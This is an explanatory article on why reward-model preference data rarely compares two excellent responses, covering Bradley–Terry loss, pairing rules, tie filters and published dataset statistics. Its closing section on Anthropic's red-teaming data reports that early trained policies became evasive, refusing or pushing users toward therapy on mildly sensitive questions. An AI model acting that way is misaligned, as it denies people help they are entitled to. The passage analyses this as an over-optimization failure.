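# Why comparisons between near-optimal behaviors are scarce in preference data

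## How a reward model learns from compared pairs

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to output a number instead of text. The number estimates how good a response to a given prompt is. Developers need this estimate because reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and shifts towards those that score highest, needs a number to maximize, and nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. They train the reward model on preference data, in which each record contains a prompt, two or more responses to it, and a judgment of which response is better. Some papers therefore call the reward model a preference model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

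Lambert observes in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter, that labelers usually compare responses because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But pairs in which both responses are excellent are scarce in preference data and hard to label. As a model improves in training, it produces excellent responses more and more often, and the reward model still has to rank them.

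### From prompts to a trained policy

The RLHF Book, which contains Lambert's chapter, divides the classic pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model. At every stage, the language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt, and researchers call this distribution a policy.

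*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case in which the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. At each turn, workers saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For a separate dataset on harmful requests, workers chose the more harmful response. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was. The researchers discarded every comparison with the weakest mark and gave the rest equal weight regardless of strength, so many of the pairs that workers found nearly equal never reached the reward model.

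Once the reward model was trained, the policy generated new responses to about half a million prompts, 137,000 from the preference data and 369,000 written by a language model. The reward model scored each response without input from labelers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely.

In the common approach described in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026), developers draw a small number of responses to each prompt from the starting policy and send labelers either one pair or all possible pairs. The comparison distribution is how often labelers see each possible pair, and it follows from the sampling without anyone having to choose it. Data are on-policy when the responses come from the policy being trained, and off-policy otherwise. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" loosely, for responses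 from the current family of models.

Training against a reward model usually includes a brake. The quantity that developers maximize is

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting policy,

where β sets the strength of the brake. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved. To compute it, one samples responses from the trained policy, divides each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, takes the logarithm, and averages. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. Han and colleagues give the known solution to this problem: the best policy assigns each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β). With β at 0.5, a response that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of e², about 7.4. Training therefore moves probability towards whatever the reward model scores highest,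 whether or not a labeler ever compared anything like it.

Best-of-n sampling uses the scores without changing the policy. It draws n responses, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues most often used n = 16 when they collected data this way. Direct Preference Optimization drops the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, using the policy's log-probability ratio in place of a score. It depends on the choice of pairs just as much as a reward model does.

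RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes supervised instruction and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its prompts from the dataset that Bai and colleagues released and its rewards from a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Its developers collected no new human labels, so their policy depends on how well someone else's reward model generalizes to its responses.

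### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between them. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of four gives 98%. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive this formula from one set of assumptions. Each response has a fixed true value, each labeler perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between a labeler's biases on the two responses follows a logistic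 distribution. Under these assumptions, labelers choose differently because their biases differ, and those biases can easily reverse a small gap.

The formula idealizes how labelers choose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that labelers judge under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable people may disagree, and that a labeler may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The formula has no term for any of this. The reward model learns whatever regularities the choices contain, including mistaken ones.

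Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For a single comparison, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and the formula puts the chance that a labeler prefers A at 69%. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler chooses B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training makes a larger change to the scores, in B's favor. If the labeler chose A and an update moves the scores to 1.3 and 0.3, the gap grows to 1.0, the predicted chance rises to 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31.

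This calculation depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same results. Bai and colleagues therefore had to subtract each reward model's average score on a common set of responses before they could compare different models.

### Orderings that no comparison fixes

The loss for a whole dataset is the average of such terms, one for each comparison, so a pair that nobody compared contributes no term. Suppose that labelers saw four responses to one prompt, preferred A to B and C to D, and made no other comparisons. One reward model gives A, B, C and D the scores 2, 1, 5 and 4, and another gives them 5, 4, 2 and 1. Both models score the preferred response one point higher in each compared pair, so both have a loss of 0.31 per comparison. The loss therefore gives no reason to choose one model over the other, even though the first scores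 C three points above A and the second scores it three points below.

Real preference data look much like this example. Sun and colleagues observe that developers typically have N/2 comparisons for N responses, since each response appears in only one pair. They contrast this with a public leaderboard that ranks whole language models by the same formula, where 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, or over 26,000 times per model. Scoring N separate items reliably requires a number of random comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. The leaderboard far exceeds this minimum, while preference data fall well below it.

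A reward model can score responses that were never compared because it is a neural network that computes each score from features of the text, using the same parameters for all texts. If clear explanations beat muddled ones in thousands of pairs, the network can give a high score to a clear explanation that no labeler has ever seen. Any ordering between uncompared responses is a generalization of this kind. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) states that scores are meaningfully comparable only between items, or features, that similar training comparisons connect. If a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, it gives no basis for ranking a poem against a program.

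The same limit can apply within a single kind of task. Suppose a dataset pairs every excellent answer with a mediocre one. The reward model will learn to score excellent answers highly, and it will rank them against each other by whatever features separated them from the mediocre answers, such as thoroughness or length. That ranking may be right, but no comparison in the data has tested it, and the features that separate excellent answers from mediocre ones may not be the ones that distinguish two excellent answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states that the choices made in building the dataset "determine which distinctions the reward model can learn."

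Experiments show that the pairing rule matters. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) examined datasets that paired the best of N responses with either a random one or the worst. When labels were few, a larger N gave a more accurate reward model but left the responses less connected by comparisons. Training on 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 with N = 2. Another reward model supplied the labels in this test, so the result shows the effect of pairing without the noise of human judgment.

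### Near-optimal, close and easy pairs

A response is near-optimal if its true quality places it in a stated top fraction, say the best 1%, of what a named policy produces for a given prompt. A near-optimal pair is a comparison between two such responses. Researchers can rarely observe true quality, so they substitute a reward model's score or a strong judge's verdict, either of which can be wrong about near-optimal responses.

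The near-optimal region has to be defined relative to a specific policy because it moves when the policy improves. Suppose training makes a policy as good as best-of-64 sampling from the old policy, with a perfect scorer doing the selection. About 47% of the new policy's responses would then fall within the old policy's best 1%. The new policy's own best 1% would correspond to roughly the best one in 6,400 responses from the old policy, so comparisons collected before training may contain no examples from that region.

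KL divergence gives a rough idea of how far a policy has moved. A policy that produced only the best 1/64 of its former responses, in their former proportions, would have a divergence of log 64, about 4.2, from the original. Bai and colleagues use the same figure for best-of-64 sampling, although the best of 64 draws falls outside the top 1/64 more than a third of the time.

A close pair is two responses with a small gap in quality, however good or bad they are. For example, two answers that get a historical date wrong, one by ten years and the other by eleven, are a close pair even though both are bad. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen response is only better than its alternative, and that both can be correct or both incorrect. Near-optimal pairs need not be close. For example, a weak policy might rarely reach the right diagnosis from a list of symptoms. If two of its answers name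 the correct illness, both are in its best 1%, but perhaps only one adds that the patient should go to hospital tonight. The gap between them could matter more than any other in the dataset. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the task among near-optimal responses as telling excellent responses from merely great ones.

A comparison is easy when the gap between the two answers' scores is so large that nearly all labelers agree, as when a correct and complete answer is compared with one that ignores the question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of four points is large enough.

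### Why reward models do worse on strong answers

Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They offered three reasons: telling sophisticated responses apart may demand greater ability, the dataset contains fewer very good responses to learn from, and two very good responses tend to have similar scores, which makes them harder to distinguish than a random pair. They attributed the decline to a combination of all three but did not measure how much each contributed. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

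If ability is the obstacle, the reward model or the labeler cannot detect the difference that matters, such as a missing case in an otherwise elegant proof. More comparisons of the same kind would help little, but a larger reward model or an expert labeler might help a good deal. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on their helpfulness data, but accuracy also rose with the amount of data, and that trend covers pairs of every quality.

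Labels are noisy when two responses have similar scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labelers choose the better response only 55% of the time when the scores differ by 0.2. Even a reward model with perfectly correct scores would then agree with a single label only 55% of the time, so some of the measured decline would appear even if the reward model had no defect. Repeated labels reduce this noise, but a larger model or more excellent responses would not. If 101 labelers judged that pair independently, the majority would pick the better response about 84% of the time. Two bad responses with equally close scores would also need repeated labels. Bai and colleagues also selected their pairs using the reward model's own scores, so some responses probably passed the threshold because the model overrated them.

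To fix scarcity, developers have to find or produce more excellent responses and have labelers compare them with each other. Bai and colleagues favored scarcity as the explanation when they discussed training, where they attributed the reward model's less reliable scores as the policy improved to a lack of high-scoring data. They collected new comparisons from each improved policy, roughly every week, and retrained the reward model on the enlarged dataset.

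## Why random pairs rarely contain two excellent answers

Pairs of excellent responses are much scarcer than single excellent responses. Suppose a fraction q of a policy's responses to each prompt is near-optimal, and developers draw both responses in a pair independently. The chance that both are near-optimal is q². The chance that exactly one is near-optimal is 2q(1 − q), because it can be either of the two.

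If q is 1%, a dataset of 100,000 pairs would contain on average 10 pairs with two near-optimal responses, 1,980 with exactly one, and 98,010 with none. The dataset would include about 2,000 near-optimal responses, but 99% of them would be paired with a worse one.

The chance that a random pair contains two excellent responses is the square of the chance that a single response is excellent, so a stricter standard makes these pairs much rarer. If only the best 0.1% of responses count as excellent, one random pair in a million contains two of them. At the earlier example's standard of one response in 6,400, one pair in about 41 million would.

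### Ranking several responses at once

Labelers can produce more pairs from the same amount of reading if they rank several responses together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes labelers ranking between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine responses give 36. Each pair still has a q² chance of containing two near-optimal responses, so the expected fraction of such pairs stays at 0.01%.

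Developers can arrange 200,000 responses as 100,000 separate pairs, or rank them in groups of nine to get 800,000 comparisons, which raises the expected number of near-optimal pairs from 10 to 80. But comparisons from one ranking are strongly correlated, and the InstructGPT researchers found that their reward model overfitted within a single pass when they shuffled all the comparisons together. They instead processed each prompt's comparisons as one unit and averaged the loss over them. Each comparison in a ranking of nine therefore carries a thirty-sixth of its prompt's weight, and near-optimal pairs contribute the same tiny share of the loss as they would if the responses were compared in separate pairs.

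In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers only to pick the best of four responses. This choice ranks the winner above the other three but leaves those three unordered, so it records three of the six possible pairs. If exactly two of the four responses are near-optimal, a reliable labeler picks one of them, so the recorded pairs include the comparison between them. The fraction of near-optimal pairs among the recorded comparisons therefore roughly doubles, to 0.02%.

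### Selecting responses before the comparison

Developers can also raise q by using best-of-n sampling to choose the responses labelers see. With a perfect scorer, the best of 16 responses is near-optimal whenever at least one of the 16 is, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^16, or 14.9%. If each response in a pair is the best of its own 16, the probability that both are near-optimal is the square of that, about 2.2%. A dataset of 100,000 pairs would then contain about 2,200 such pairs instead of 10. But each pair requires generating 32 responses, and for both responses to be near-optimal in half of all pairs, developers would need to choose each one from 123. Zhang and colleagues call sampling from the starting model extremely inefficient for this purpose.

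The 2.2% is an upper bound because it is the fraction for a scorer that always picks a near-optimal response when the pool contains one. If the scorer does so in only 60% of those pools, the chance that a selected response is near-optimal falls from 14.9% to 8.9%, and the fraction of near-optimal pairs falls to 0.8%. Choosing at random would bring the fraction back to 0.01%, and a scorer that favored a flaw, such as padding, could push it lower.

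The scorer also has to be trained. Bai and colleagues selected responses with a reward model trained on their first batch of data, which included 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. If those were random pairs, about four of them had two responses from the policy's best 1%. The second batch, collected with this selection, held 52,000 helpfulness comparisons. Even if every response had been the best of 16 samples, the expected number of pairs with both responses in the top 1% would have been about 1,150, and a reward model whose training data included about four such pairs was unlikely to select perfectly.

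### Whether easy comparisons dominate

Easy comparisons usually don't dominate preference data when pairs are drawn at random from a single policy. Ziegler and colleagues noted that pairs of similar outputs played a large role in their training because both outputs came from one policy.

Sun and colleagues consider a case where the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution. If its standard deviation is one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, labelers choose the better response in about 67.5% of random pairs. The gap is below one point in 52% of pairs and above four points, large enough to make the comparison easy, in only 0.5%. With ten times the variance, labelers choose correctly in 84% of pairs, but only 37% of pairs are easy. Easy comparisons become a majority only when the standard deviation exceeds about 4.2 points. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that score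 gaps also cluster near zero in real data from HelpSteer, a public preference dataset.

Most of these close pairs lie in the middle of the quality range. A close pair at a given level of quality needs two responses at that level, so the density of very close pairs is proportional to the square of the density of single responses. Squaring a bell curve gives a narrower bell curve with half the variance, so 84% of very close pairs lie within one standard deviation of the average, compared with 68% of single responses. Only about one very close pair in 2,000 lies in the best 1%. A dataset can therefore contain many near-ties but few comparisons between excellent answers.

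Under the same assumption, the two responses in nearly all near-optimal pairs are close in quality. Their average gap is about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for random pairs. The 0.3 figure depends on the shape of the distribution. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) plotted the reward-model scores of 400 responses to each of two prompts and approximated them with normal curves, but they warn that scores are often skewed or clustered. If the distribution had a long upper tail, two near-optimal responses could differ a great deal. The expected number of near-optimal pairs would still be 10 in 100,000, because it depends only on q and independence.

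### How pairing rules change the comparison distribution

Many developers now generate a pool of responses for each prompt, have a reward model or another language model judge them, and use a rule to pick two to compare, instead of comparing random responses. The table gives the expected number of near-optimal pairs under several rules, assuming a perfect judge and independent responses from one policy with q at 1%.

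| Pairing rule | Responses generated per pair | Near-optimal pairs in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 2 | 10 |
| Best against worst of 4 | 4 | 0.001 |
| Best against random, from 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Best against random, from 16 | 16 | 76 |
| Top two of 16 | 16 | 1,090 |
| Best of 16 against best of another 16 | 32 | 2,210 |
| Top two of 32 | 32 | 4,070 |

Pairing the best response with the worst almost eliminates near-optimal pairs. The worst response in a pool is near-optimal only if every response is, which has probability q^N for a pool of N, where q is the chance that a single response is near-optimal. Xiao and colleagues describe this rule as conventional, usually with five samples. With q at 1%, the probability for five samples is one in ten billion. The rule also widens the quality gap between paired responses. If quality is normally distributed, the best and worst of 16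 responses differ by about 3.5 standard deviations on average. Easy comparisons can therefore dominate a dataset when developers pair responses this way. A larger pool puts more excellent responses into the dataset but makes it less likely that two of them are paired with each other.

Pairing the best response with a random one adds very few near-optimal pairs. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe the version used for the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, in which a judge scores four responses and the highest-scoring one is paired with a random choice from the other three. However large the pool, the fraction of near-optimal pairs cannot exceed q, because the second response is drawn at random from the responses other than the best. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* represents this limit as a star, with the best response at the center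 and every comparison connecting it to one of the others.

A third approach pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's and can work without a judge. Melikidze and colleagues test a version that always prefers the response of Qwen 3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, to that of Qwen 3 0.6B, which has 0.6 billion. They report that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 also used this approach. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes its preference data as "high-contrast." The chance that both responses in a pair are near-optimal is the strong model's chance of producing such a response multiplied by the weak model's. Suppose 20% of the strong model's responses and 0.1% of the weak model's are as good as the trained policy's best 1%. Then 100,000 pairs would contain about 20 near-optimal ones, compared with 4,000 if both responses came from the strong model.

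The strong model need not be strong in absolute terms. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers from models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. If each smaller model matches the trained model's best 1% of answers at most 1% of the time, then on average at most 10 in 100,000 pairs will contain two near-optimal answers.

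Comparing the top two responses in a pool adds the most near-optimal pairs. For the same 32 generated responses, it yields almost twice as many as comparing the best responses from two separate pools of 16, because splitting the responses loses the pair whenever both near-optimal responses fall into the same pool. Zhang and colleagues use the top two of a pool when they refine written grading criteria. With enough samples, developers can pick pairs from the top on nearly every prompt. Xiao and colleagues generated 200 responses per prompt. One of their 21 pairings compared the highest-scoring response with the one nearest to two standard deviations above the average. If the reward model's scores follow a normal curve, that second response is at the edge of the top 2.3%.

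Discarding ties can remove comparisons between excellent answers from a dataset. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares every pair of candidate answers to legal questions by a fixed sequence of criteria: whether the answer properly attempts or declines the question, then whether the supplied documents support it, then correctness and completeness. The first criterion on which two answers differ decides the preference. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a preference and the rest were discarded as ties. Two answers that meet every criterion always tie, so the final dataset contains no comparison between them, even if a lawyer would clearly prefer one. The discarded ties also include pairs of equally bad answers, and the totals don't show how many there were of each kind.

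### Prompts with uniformly good or bad responses

So far, q has been the same for every prompt because near-optimal responses were defined as a top fraction of the policy's responses to each prompt. Developers often care instead about a fixed standard, such as a correct and complete answer. The fraction of responses that meet a fixed standard varies by prompt, so two responses to the same prompt are no longer independent. If the first is excellent, the prompt is probably easy, and the second is more likely to be excellent too.

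When q, the probability that a response is excellent, varies between prompts, the fraction of pairs with two excellent responses is the average of q² over prompts, which equals the square of the average q plus the variance of q. In the extreme case, every response to 1% of prompts is excellent and no response to any other prompt is. The overall share of excellent responses is still 1%, but 100,000 pairs now contain 1,000 pairs of excellent responses, instead of the 10 expected if q were 1% for every prompt. A dataset can therefore contain many such pairs overall even though all of them come from the easiest prompts. Choosing the best of 16 responses does not help on the other 99% of prompts, because none of the 16 is excellent.

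Some pipelines also remove pairs from these easy prompts. *Language Ranker* (2025) describes a system that generates 100 responses per prompt, samples small groups from them, and keeps only groups with both a positive and a negative example, so it discards uniformly good groups as well as uniformly bad ones. Comparing responses to different prompts also makes pairs of excellent answers rarer. If developers pair prompts at random, the two responses become independent again, and the fraction of such pairs falls back to the square of the average q. Sun and colleagues prove that when quality is normally distributed, the expected quality gap between responses to different prompts is at least as large as the gap between responses to the same prompt.

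Badly written prompts are one cause of uniformly poor responses. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by the quality of their wording and sampled responses to each from an 8-billion-parameter model. Both the best and the worst of N responses scored higher when the prompt was well written. They then generated two responses to each prompt and had a language model rewrite the prompt, up to three times, if either response scored below a threshold. They set the threshold at about the top 30% of initial scores. If the two responses in a random pair were independent, both would pass about 9% of the time.

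Rewriting prompts this way can create pairs of good responses where sampling and selection would find none, though 30% is a much looser standard than 1%. Rewriting also changes the question. Human evaluators judged that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the core of the original task, so the better responses to roughly one prompt in nine may answer something the user did not ask.

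## What preference datasets contain

Most published figures on preference datasets describe the gap in quality between the two responses in a pair. They come from labelers who rate how strongly they prefer one response, or from reward models that score both. Far fewer figures describe how good the two responses are, which researchers would need to know to count near-optimal pairs.

### How strongly labelers preferred one response

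Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models (Touvron, Martin et al., *Llama 2*, 2023). Labelers wrote a prompt and had to choose between responses from two variants of the model. They then rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure."

The labelers worked in 14 weekly batches while the chat model improved. The share of pairs with similar responses rose sharply over that time, and the share marked significantly better fell. The appendix plots this trend without stating percentages. Later batches were also larger, and the last four contain 55% of all comparisons, so the full dataset has more close pairs than it would if the batches were equal in size.

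Touvron and colleagues attribute the trend to improvements in the model, which left labelers choosing between two equally good responses. But Meta also asked labelers to start with simple prompts and move to harder ones. Reward-model scores for the responses fell from batch to batch, which the researchers took as a sign that the prompts were getting harder. Some of the later near-ties could therefore be between equally flawed answers to difficult questions.

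The best source for exact shares is a smaller NVIDIA dataset, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024). Three to five labelers rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no tie option, because the researchers wanted labelers to look closely at small differences. The team averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair and rounded to the nearest whole number. The result was zero for 22% of pairs, a slight preference for 33%, and "better" or "much better" for 45%.

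About a fifth of the pairs in this dataset have a score of zero, which means that labelers saw a small difference but disagreed about which side was better. The researchers had already dropped the 10% of tasks in which the three ratings spanned more than two points. Under these rules, an average can round to zero only if all three ratings are slight preferences and they split two to one.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's next dataset, contains 40,476 pairs of responses from 17 models of widely varying size. The two responses in a pair always come from different models. Ratings for general, scientific and programming tasks, which make up 80% of the data, cluster around "better" in one direction or the other. Ratings for multilingual tasks instead peak near zero, as ratings in HelpSteer2-Preference do.

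The researchers suggest two explanations for why the multilingual ratings peak near zero. A different company managed the multilingual labelers, who may have hedged more, and the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between models. Neither explanation fits all the data by itself. Scale AI managed the labelers for the other tasks and also supplied those for HelpSteer2-Preference, where ratings peak at zero too. The programming and multilingual prompts both came from ShareGPT, a collection of prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT, yet only the multilingual ratings peak near zero. The share of slight preferences may depend on how a company trains its labelers as well as on the responses, so comparing that share across datasets is risky.

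Some datasets let labelers declare a tie. MultiPref, which Kaufmann and colleagues used in their experiments, contains 10,461 pairs with four judgments each, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. After the researchers removed pairs with very long texts, 26% of the individual judgments were ties. Ties are less common on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% among closely matched models. Two versions of one policy are likely to be closely matched, whether they are strong or weak.

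### Gaps measured by reward models

Bai and colleagues gave equal weight to every comparison they kept. Later researchers used reward models to estimate the gap in quality between the paired responses in HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's data.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on this dataset, each with the comparisons in a different order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged the ten results. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning the models scored the rejected response higher on average even though they had trained on the opposite label. Many other pairs had averages just above zero. The researchers roughly classed the fifth of pairs with the lowest averages as mislabeled, the next fifth as ambiguous, and the rest as normal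 pairs with clear differences.

These close pairs had passed Anthropic's filter because a crowdworker had marked each preference as stronger than the weakest level. A worker's stated strength of preference evidently poorly predicts the gap a reward model will measure.

In one of the ambiguous pairs, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The average gap between them is only 0.003, but neither response offers any part of a routine.

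A gap near zero can also mean that the reward models failed to detect a real difference. All ten were trained on the same data, so they probably share many errors that averaging their scores would not remove. All ten could give nearly equal scores to two excellent responses that differ in a subtle way.

*When Data is the Algorithm* applied one existing reward model to five open datasets. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The remaining 20–30% is close to the share of negative gaps in Anthropic's data. A pair may be reversed because the label is wrong, because the reward model is wrong, or because the gap is too small for the labeler or the model to judge reliably. These percentages don't distinguish between the three cases.

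The gaps varied more widely in TuluDPO, ORPO and UltraFeedback than in HelpSteer. The audit cites the HelpSteer2-Preference paper as the source of its HelpSteer data, so many HelpSteer pairs are close according to both the reward model's scores and the human labels. Reversals were less common in the fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot. Some of its pairs contain functionally identical programs that differ only in added commentary.

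Similarity in wording is another rough measure of how close two responses are in quality. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured how similar the responses in each pair were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Anthropic's data had many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. But similar wording does not guarantee similar quality, since two proofs can match in every line except the one with the error.

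### How good both responses were

Two datasets can have the same distribution of preference strengths but very different numbers of near-optimal pairs. Suppose one compares responses from a policy that nearly always solves the task, and the other compares responses from a policy that usually misinterprets it. In both, labelers might give 45% of pairs a clear preference and 33% a slight one. Researchers need a separate rating of each response to find the pairs in which both are excellent.

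In HelpSteer2-Preference, labelers also graded the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues plotted the preferences against the difference between the two grades, so a pair graded 4 and 4 falls in the same column as a pair graded 1 and 1. Labelers consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal grades. Counting the pairs in which both responses were graded 4 would be a start towards measuring how many comparisons are near-optimal, but the grades are too coarse to identify the best 1% of responses.

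Meta's safety data includes a simpler label for each response, safe or unsafe. In 47% of the pairs both responses were safe, in 35% both were unsafe, and in 18% only the preferred response was safe. Touvron and colleagues left out pairs in which the labeler preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. In the remaining pairs, 56% of the responses were safe. If the two responses in each pair had been independent, about 31% of pairs would have contained two safe responses and 49% would have contained one of each. The excluded pairs explain part of the difference. The rest fits the pattern in which responses to the same prompt tend to be all good or all bad.

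A bare refusal counts as safe, so the 47% includes pairs in which neither response shows any skill. Quality filters tend to set a similarly low bar. In HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, Wang and colleagues removed every pair for which at least one labeler judged both responses invalid. This rule removes some of the worst pairs but does not identify the best.

Bai and colleagues provide better evidence about high-scoring responses. They scored helpfulness responses from three sources: the initial models, best-of-n sampling, and models already trained with RLHF. The second and third sources supplied far more high-scoring responses than the first, and they account for 74,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. But the scores are plotted for individual responses, so their plot doesn't show how often two high-scoring responses were compared with each other. They also used a reward model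 trained on data from all three sources, which may have overrated some of the highest-scoring responses.

### Removing ties and weak preferences

Developers often pay labelers to judge close pairs and then discard the results. Meta used such pairs for Llama 2, treating those marked "negligibly better" as ordinary comparisons in reward-model training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar four-level scale, but Meta discarded pairs marked "slightly better" or "marginally better" and kept only those marked "significantly better" or "better," both for the reward model and for Direct Preference Optimization. The same rule would keep about 45% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference.

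NVIDIA's researchers excluded pairs with an average rating of zero from HelpSteer2-Preference because they considered the labels unreliable and likely to add noise. Excluding these pairs and the tasks with wide disagreement removed about 30% of the data and left 7,118 pairs. In every remaining pair, all three ratings favor the same response, since ratings that disagree about which response is better either span more than two points or average zero. The public release of HelpSteer3-Preference includes its zero-rated pairs, but Wang and colleagues did not train their reward models on them.

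Such filters remove near-optimal pairs much more often than other pairs, because two responses from the top of a distribution usually have similar quality. Suppose again that quality is normally distributed, that developers pair responses at random, and that labelers report each gap's size accurately. The table shows the effect of discarding the closest pairs, using two cutoffs based on the shares in HelpSteer2-Preference.

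| Pairs discarded | Near-optimal pairs lost | Near-optimal pairs per 100,000 remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 |
| Closest 22% (zeros) | About 70% | About 4 |
| Closest 55% (zeros and slight preferences) | About 97% | Fewer than 1 |

Real filters would be less selective, because labelers misjudge gaps in quality and some excellent responses differ a great deal. A developer who collects more comparisons between excellent responses and then applies the Llama 3 rule could still discard most of the added comparisons.

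Meta's pipeline also had a step that could add pairs of good responses. After choosing a response, labelers could improve it, either by editing it or by giving the model feedback and asking for a revision. The edited response then ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one. If the chosen response was already excellent, this produced a comparison between two excellent responses. Only some of the data includes an edited response.

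Filtering by reward-model score can have a similar effect to filtering by preference strength. *When Data is the Algorithm* built a new dataset from the five it audited, initially keeping only pairs in which the reward model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one. For the four datasets not limited to code, the chosen response also had to score above the 25th percentile. The rejected response had no minimum score, so a good answer paired with a terrible one passes easily, while a pair of excellent answers is dropped if the reward model scores the rejected one higher.

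Researchers often filter test sets in a similar way. Kaufmann and colleagues ignored ties in MultiPref when training and when evaluating their reward models. For *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognizing emotions, three labelers compared two descriptions of the emotions in each of 1,000 videos. The organizers kept the 380 comparisons on which the labelers reached a consensus, then removed the only tie among them. A reward model can do well on a test set like this even if it ranks close pairs badly, because most of the pairs that divided the labelers are gone.

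### Anthropic's red-teaming data

Anthropic's data on harmful requests had few comparisons between near-optimal responses for a different reason. Crowdworkers red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to provoke it into harmful behavior, and each conversation continued from the response they chose as more harmful.

Choosing the more harmful of two responses is as informative as choosing the less harmful one, since either choice ranks the pair. But the choice also affects later turns. Suppose a user asks how to get revenge on a former employer, and the model produces one response that talks the user down and one that suggests sabotage. If the worker chooses sabotage, both responses at the next turn follow a conversation in which the assistant has already cooperated. The reward model therefore gets no training data on how the more skillful conversation might have developed. Bai and colleagues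 write that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like. Each conversation has about four comparisons, so this problem could affect roughly three quarters of the red-teaming data.

The red-teaming responses also came almost entirely from the initial models. Of about 44,000 comparisons, 42,000 used those models, 2,000 used best-of-n sampling, and none used models trained with RLHF. In the helpfulness data, 63% of comparisons used best-of-n sampling or RLHF models. The red-teaming data therefore had few excellent responses to compare, even at the first turn.

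Policies trained earlier in the project became evasive. They gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a policy can probably score very well on harmlessness by saying it can't answer, which requires little more than recognizing a harmful request. During training, the policy's harmlessness score rose into the upper tail of the red-teaming data, where the reward model had few examples, while its helpfulness score stayed within the range of the helpfulness data. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and probably under-optimized for helpfulness.

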